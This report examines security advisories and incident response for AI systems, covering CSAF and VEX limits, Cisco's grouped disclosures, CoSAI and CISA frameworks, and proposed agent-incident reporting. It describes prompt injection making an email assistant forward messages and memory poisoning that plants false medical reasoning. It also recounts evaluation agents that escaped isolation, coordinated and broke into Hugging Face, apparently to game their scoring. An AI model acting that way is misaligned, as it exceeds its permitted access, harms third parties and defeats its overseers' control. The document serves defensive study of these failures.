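The supplier can replace the model, its instructions or its filters without changing the product's name, and each change can make the attack easier or harder. An advisory that lists `mail-assistant` as affected may be out of date within a week. Adding dates would help, unless the supplier moves customers to a new model in stages. An AIBOM would work better. The supplier could give each combination of model, prompts, filters and tools a build number, and return that number with every reply. Customers can't identify the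 build themselves because they can't fingerprint a model they can't download.

The VEX status "affected" is easier to assign than it looks. It depends on whether an attacker can exploit the flaw, and an attacker who succeeds 6% of the time can send more emails.

"Fixed" is the most difficult status to apply. Suppose the supplier updates the model, and the researcher's next 200 attempts all fail. If the attack still worked in 0.5% of independent attempts, the model would pass that test more than a third of the time (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Someone who sent 1,000 such emails would have a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993), and a new wording might work more often. The supplier can describe the test in the advisory's free text, but CSAF 2.0 has no field for a success rate, so a scanner can't act on the result.

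Fixing the software around the model would be better. If the assistant needs the user's approval before it sends anything to a new address, the hidden instructions can no longer make it forward messages unnoticed, whichever model is running. The supplier can test this approval step like any other feature and mark a particular build as fixed.

The execution-bound method would not have found this flaw, because it starts by matching components to vulnerabilities that already have identifiers. It also would not show whether the fix had worked. It checks which components ran and ignores the model's output so that every replay gives the same result, but the success of an attack that works 6% of the time depends on that output.

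Other researchers might then report fifty more wordings with the same effect. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a numbering authority should consider whether flaws can be fixed independently when it decides if they are separate. If the approval step stops all fifty, they are one vulnerability and need one advisory.

### Does every flaw need its own advisory?

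AI is also finding flaws in conventional products faster than suppliers can write them up. Microsoft's monthly release covered 975 vulnerabilities in September 2026 and 1,415 in October, up from an average of about 100 before June, according to Dontje's *There's only so much code* (2026), a post on the blog of Cisco's threat research group. Axios' *Cisco revamps vulnerability disclosures for the AI era* reported that Cisco used AI to scan 1.8 billion lines of its own code in eight weeks, which the company said would previously have taken about eight years.

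In May 2026, Cisco responded by announcing that it would no longer publish separate advisories for some flaws it finds itself, even if their severity scores would previously have qualified them for one. The full policy took effect in July. Cisco now plans to publish advisories on the first and third Wednesdays of each month, with seven days' notice of the products involved. It collects fixes into "hardening releases" and groups flaws by type of weakness. Each group gets one "umbrella" CVE number, with the severity score of its most severe flaw. Most low-risk findings no longer get individual advisories. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting can still get their own advisory at any time, and the rules for third-party and open-source components have not changed.

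Russ Smoak, a Cisco vice president, signed both announcements. Santos does not seem to have commented on the policy. In the 2019 post on the rise in vulnerability reports, Santos wrote that Cisco disclosed flaws "regardless of how the vulnerability was found or who found it", and that Cisco had found most of them itself. Santos was describing Cisco's practice at the time, so the contrast shows a change at Cisco but not necessarily in Santos's views.

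Cisco's best argument is that one update fixes every flaw in the group, so deciding on each one separately would be wasted work for a customer who installs it. Cisco also argues that assessing every flaw and devising workarounds "will not be manageable" at the new volume, and that a fixed calendar lets customers plan their updates. Less detail may slow attackers a little, though they can compare the old and new software to see what changed.

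Customers who can't update at once are at a disadvantage. Some systems need a complete restart, and others need days of testing first. Those customers want to know whether a flaw is in a feature they use and whether they can block it in the meantime. A firewall advisory that Cisco (2026) published on 16 September has eight CVE numbers, each for a whole class of weakness, and offers no workarounds. Attackers were already exploiting two of the underlying flaws. Cisco gave those two their own advisories, as its policy promises, but they also show that others may already know about a flaw found in internal testing.

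Even counting the flaws has become difficult. Cisco released fixes for its IOS XR router software in September. Plumb (2026), in *Cisco bundles fixes for multiple vulnerabilities, some critical, into one patch*, reported seven vulnerabilities, while Fadilpašić (2026), in *Cisco patches three critical vulnerabilities as part of 'comprehensive internal security review'*, counted eight in what appears to be the same release. Both were probably counting groups of flaws. Erik Avakian of Info-Tech Research Group told Plumb that Cisco had not explicitly said that all the issues could let an attacker run code.

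Grouping also makes VEX less precise. If one number covers twelve flaws, a product is "not affected" only when none of the twelve is exploitable in it, and a customer who doesn't know what the twelve are can't check that. Grouping is also a problem for the execution-bound method, which compares the conditions for a specific attack with what the monitor recorded, because a group has no single set of conditions. The effect is limited as long as Cisco doesn't group flaws in open-source components, since the method relies mainly on databases of open-source flaws.

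Inconsistent numbering can disrupt security teams' processes and lead to missed patches, according to *VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026). Jericho has worked on vulnerability databases for more than two decades and was writing about them in general. The CVE Board's minutes for 2 September record a plan to require separate numbering, which is currently only recommended. If that happens, Cisco would probably have to stop grouping or seek an exception, which the board can approve case by case under the CVE Program's rules.

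Cisco is right that nobody can read a thousand advisories a month, but a scanner can read a CSAF file that lists hundreds of flaws. The work of assessing each flaw is a more serious objection, but for a low-risk flaw Cisco could publish only an identifier, the affected versions and the fixed version. Customers who update promptly could ignore these entries, and other customers would still have a complete record.

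## How should an AI security incident be handled?

In January 2025 Santos endorsed the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a US government guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems. In a statement that CISA released with it, Santos called the playbook "a critical framework for developing agile and proactive defense strategies". This was one of five endorsements from company representatives, and Santos did not comment on particular steps.

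In the playbook, CISA asks companies that build, supply or use AI to report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems voluntarily through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other governments. CISA also explains what it may do with the information. About 150 specialists helped to shape the playbook in two practice exercises. In *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the US standards institute NIST, Raunak and Cihon (2026) quote the playbook's definition of an incident as an event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes", without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of the information on them. Cisco's definition of an AI vulnerability uses the same three properties.

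Companies hesitate to share such information because it could help someone sue them. The main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, the Act gives companies some protection from liability when they share qualifying information under its rules. It also has safeguards covering disclosure, legal privilege and regulators' use of the information. It does not protect companies from liability for the mistake that led to the incident.

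That protection may soon lapse. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it with short extensions. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Banks and utilities want Congress to extend the Act until 2035. Until Congress extends it again, a company can't count on the protection for an incident it discovers in January 2027.

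### Five kinds of incident

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), published by CoSAI, is the most detailed guidance on responding to an AI incident from any body that Santos helps lead. He is not listed among its two leads or ten editors, so its advice is not necessarily his. The framework adapts NIST's general incident response guidance to AI. In a blog post, CoSAI (2025) explained why the framework is needed. Responders to an ordinary breach isolate the compromised machines, patch them and restore from backups, but an attacker may only have to "ask your AI chatbot the right questions".

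The framework sorts incidents into five domains:

| Domain | Examples |
|---|---|
| Data | Poisoned training data, leaked data, tampered inputs |
| Model | A stolen model, a hidden backdoor, private training data extracted from answers |
| Deployment | Prompt injection, jailbreaking, rogue agents |
| Infrastructure | Unauthorised access, overloading a service, attacks on software libraries |
| User interaction | AI-written malware and phishing, manipulated outputs, exploited hallucinations, cultural bias |

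The last row conflicts with the scope statement at the end of the same document, which excludes bias detection, hallucinations, misinformation, deepfakes and the generation of malware or phishing from CoSAI's work. Four of the five incident types in the user interaction domain concern these excluded subjects. The executive summary separately lists algorithmic bias and deepfakes among its incident types.

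A broad list has some value because a biased or otherwise strange output can be the first sign of an attack. But the framework's six sample playbooks, which give step-by-step instructions for particular attacks, do not cover bias, deepfakes or hallucinations. A security team that uses the list to decide what to accept will accept some cases it has no instructions for. The definition in CISA's playbook is a better test of whether a case belongs to the security team.

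### What to record and what to switch off

CoSAI recommends recording the time, user's identity, prompt, answer and model version for each exchange with an AI system. The log should also include the documents the system retrieved, the tools it called and a session number that links records from different services. Responders could then use an AIBOM to identify the components of the logged model version.

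Keeping the raw answers matters because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. The email assistant in the earlier example leaked messages in 6% of attempts. If its owner kept only the prompts, an investigator who reran the attack ten times would have a 54% chance of seeing no leak (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54) and might decide that the complaint was mistaken.

Complete logs are also a privacy risk because they contain whatever users typed, including private messages and medical questions. CoSAI recommends privacy controls and advises companies to decide at the design stage how long to keep the data. That choice is difficult because some attacks do nothing visible for months, and a company that deletes its logs after 30 days may be unable to trace how the damage began.

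The first steps to contain an attack depend on the type of system:

| System | Containment |
|---|---|
| Model on its own | Check inputs, filter content, make answers less random |
| Model with memory | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation history |
| Model that retrieves documents | Quarantine the data source, check what the model retrieves |
| Agent with tools | Disable the tools, tighten permissions |
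| Agent that also retrieves documents | Combine these measures |

Disabling an agent's tools is probably the most effective of these measures, because an agent without tools can only write text. Making answers less random is the weakest, since a malicious prompt that works reliably will keep working. Purging the history destroys evidence, so CoSAI wants responders to make forensic copies first. Copying first is right for memory and documents, but if an agent is sending files to a stranger, the team should disable its tools at once and copy the evidence afterwards.

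### A poisoned memory, from detection to recovery

Some AI agents store notes on past tasks and consult them during similar ones. In a memory injection attack known as MINJA, an attacker with no special access asks ordinary-looking questions that lead the agent to store false reasoning, which it later relies on when answering someone else. The three cases that CoSAI's framework presents as "real world" come from researchers' experiments. In one, an agent working with medical records stored made-up reasoning about a patient's treatment and used it in later answers.

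Suppose a hospital uses such an agent, and a doctor notices that it has recommended a drug the patient should not take. With the hospital's details added, CoSAI's playbook for this attack would go like this:

1. **Detection.** Monitoring software checks new memories for suspicious reasoning. In this case it missed one, and the doctor raises the alarm.
2. **Containment.** The hospital's responders block access to the suspect memories and isolate the session from users.
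3. **Notification.** They send the security team a copy of the memory, the logs and the questions that seem to have planted the false reasoning.
4. **Investigation.** Analysts compare the suspect memory with earlier, harmless ones to confirm the attack.
5. **Repair.** They delete or relabel the false memories, and reset the agent if the attack has changed how it plans.
6. **Record.** They log the incident so that they can look for the same pattern later.

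The playbook ends there, but the hospital still has to find every patient whose answers relied on the false memory and tell their doctors. It can find them only if the logs record which memories the agent used for each answer. The hospital also has to check that the attack no longer works before putting the agent back into service. CoSAI's general guidance covers telling users and trying to reproduce the attack, but the MINJA playbook includes neither step. CoSAI's playbook for stolen cloud credentials does include notifying regulators and customers.

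Detection is the least reliable step. CoSAI warns that standard tests miss a planted memory unless a particular question triggers it, so a user may well complain before any automatic alert. Deleting the memory doesn't stop the attacker from planting another. Keeping each user's memories separate is a more lasting repair, but if the agent came from an outside supplier, the supplier has to make that change. The hospital should therefore report the flaw to the supplier's PSIRT, which can also warn other customers.

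CoSAI wrote the playbooks in CACAO, an OASIS format for security procedures that software can carry out, and describes them in a blog post as "immediately usable by security operations teams". People can follow them, but software probably can't run most of them yet, because five of the six contain a `decision` step, which is not one of the CACAO step types the framework lists. A team would first have to rewrite those steps with `if` or `switch`.

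### When the agent is the attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, seemingly mainly to learn how the evaluation was scoring them.

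CoSAI's framework is of some use to Hugging Face because it lists "unauthorised access" as an infrastructure incident, and the response to an intruder is much the same whether the intruder is a person or a program. It fits OpenAI's side of the incident badly because, as far as METR's findings show, nobody had poisoned OpenAI's data or injected a prompt. The nearest match is "rogue agentic AI", which the framework covers in a single table row. CoSAI defines it as an agent "taking unexpected actions" and gives the example of an assistant that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". Even that assistant may not be acting on its own, since an attacker could have hidden an instruction to wait for that word. The row doesn't distinguish a harmless mistake from an attack on another company.

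Some of the general advice would still have helped. Records of tool calls and sessions let investigators work out what each agent did, and disabling the tools is the right first step. But the framework's containment advice doesn't cover hundreds of coordinated agents. The response team would have to stop them all at once and close the channel between them, or the remaining agents could continue. The framework's advice on communication is mainly about users, regulators and AI providers, whereas OpenAI's most urgent call was to Hugging Face.

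NIST's outline from May 2026, two months before the intrusion, has a clearer category for it. Raunak and Cihon divide AI incidents into attacks on AI, which they define as CISA's playbook does, and harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. Their examples of malfunction include reward hacking, in which a system pursues a high score instead of the intended task. Given the agents' focus on their scores, this reasonably describes OpenAI's side of the incident. For Hugging Face, the same event was an ordinary cyberattack, so the response has to address both a malfunction and a cyberattack.

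NIST plans to update cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI and, separately, to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction. The recommendations will focus on harm to national security and public safety, so they might not cover a break-in at a private company unless NIST interprets that focus broadly. The slides are an early sketch for a workshop, and NIST was still asking participants whether existing guidance was sufficient.

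### Who has to act?

Several companies may supply parts of one AI system, and each can blame another when it fails. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) tries to settle this in advance with the rule that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. Its main example is a prompt injection that makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data:

| Party | Accountable for |
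|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documenting known weaknesses |
| Cloud or platform provider | Isolating customers from one another to limit the damage |
| Application developer | Guardrails, input checks and limits on the chatbot's access to data |
| Organisation using the chatbot | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and having incident response procedures |

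This is useful because those involved can work on four specific repairs instead of arguing about fault. The organisation using the chatbot is the natural choice to lead the response, since it knows whose data leaked and has the procedures. It often can't make the repairs itself, so its contracts should set deadlines for each supplier to provide logs and fixes.

The rule that each activity has one accountable party does not hold for the most autonomous agents. CoSAI grades autonomy from level 0, where the system only provides information, to level 5, where it makes decisions across different areas and people review them afterwards. At the lowest levels the user or organisation is accountable for what the agent does, and at levels 2 and 3 the application developer is. At levels 4 and 5, the developer and the supplier of the agent platform share accountability, even though these are the cases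 where a quick decision matters most.

CoSAI also wants people to be able to stop any autonomous agent immediately. In its example table, an incident commander orders a halt within about ten seconds of a safety violation. In an example from the 2025 framework, the commander is accountable for taking a model offline but consults the legal team, which nobody can do in ten seconds. Companies should agree in advance which violations trigger an automatic halt, and leave the legal consultation for when they are deciding whether to restart.

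None of this is much help to an outsider that an agent attacks. The framework's eight roles cover those who build, supply, use or govern the AI system, and Hugging Face did none of these in OpenAI's evaluation. The agents were OpenAI's own, so it was fairly clear that OpenAI had to stop them. Hugging Face needed to be warned promptly and given the evidence to work out what the agents had touched.

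### Sharing reports of agent incidents

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), in which members would report incidents caused by AI agents. Contributors from Cisco, Hugging Face, Nvidia and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Santos does not seem to have commented on it.

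Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* set out the main duties. Members would report an incident if an AI system accesses someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. They would also report some near misses. The deadlines are:

- **As soon as possible:** notify the affected organisations.
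- **Within four business days:** send SAFE a confidential first report.
- **Within 30 days:** publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate.
- **Within 90 days:** provide an update on the repairs.

Members would have to keep the prompts, tool calls and records of the agent's permissions and credentials. The draft also requires an operator to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly be a reportable incident. CISA's playbook suits the intrusion less well because it defines an incident by the harm to an AI system and the systems connected with it, and Hugging Face's servers were neither part of OpenAI's agents nor created by them.

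SAFE's weakness is that it offers no legal protection to companies that report. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That may be true of near misses, but a company whose agent has broken into another firm has much more to lose. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. A company in that position will probably ask its lawyers before it describes its failures to a group that includes its competitors.

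The alliance's model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others in aviation. US regulators encourage pilots to use it by generally waiving penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. SAFE copies the confidential reports but lacks that incentive. The alliance can't grant immunity, so Congress or regulators would have to. They could bar the use of the report in court while leaving the company liable to victims for the damage.

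Customers also can't learn from a confidential report whether an incident affects them. CSAF already has a profile for informing them, called "security incident response". It requires a written note about the incident and a link to further information, but no list of vulnerabilities. A company can also use it to respond to an incident elsewhere. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, a supplier that had downloaded models from the platform could have used it to say whether its products were affected.

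CoSAI points to another OASIS format, STIX 2.1, for sharing information about AI attacks. STIX suits defenders who want to recognise an attacker's methods, while the CSAF profile suits a public notice to customers, such as SAFE's 30-day report. The profile's main limitation is that most of the incident description would be free text. CSAF 2.0 has no fields for an agent's permissions, its tool calls or whether a person could have stopped it, so software could find and sort the notices but could not easily compare what went wrong.
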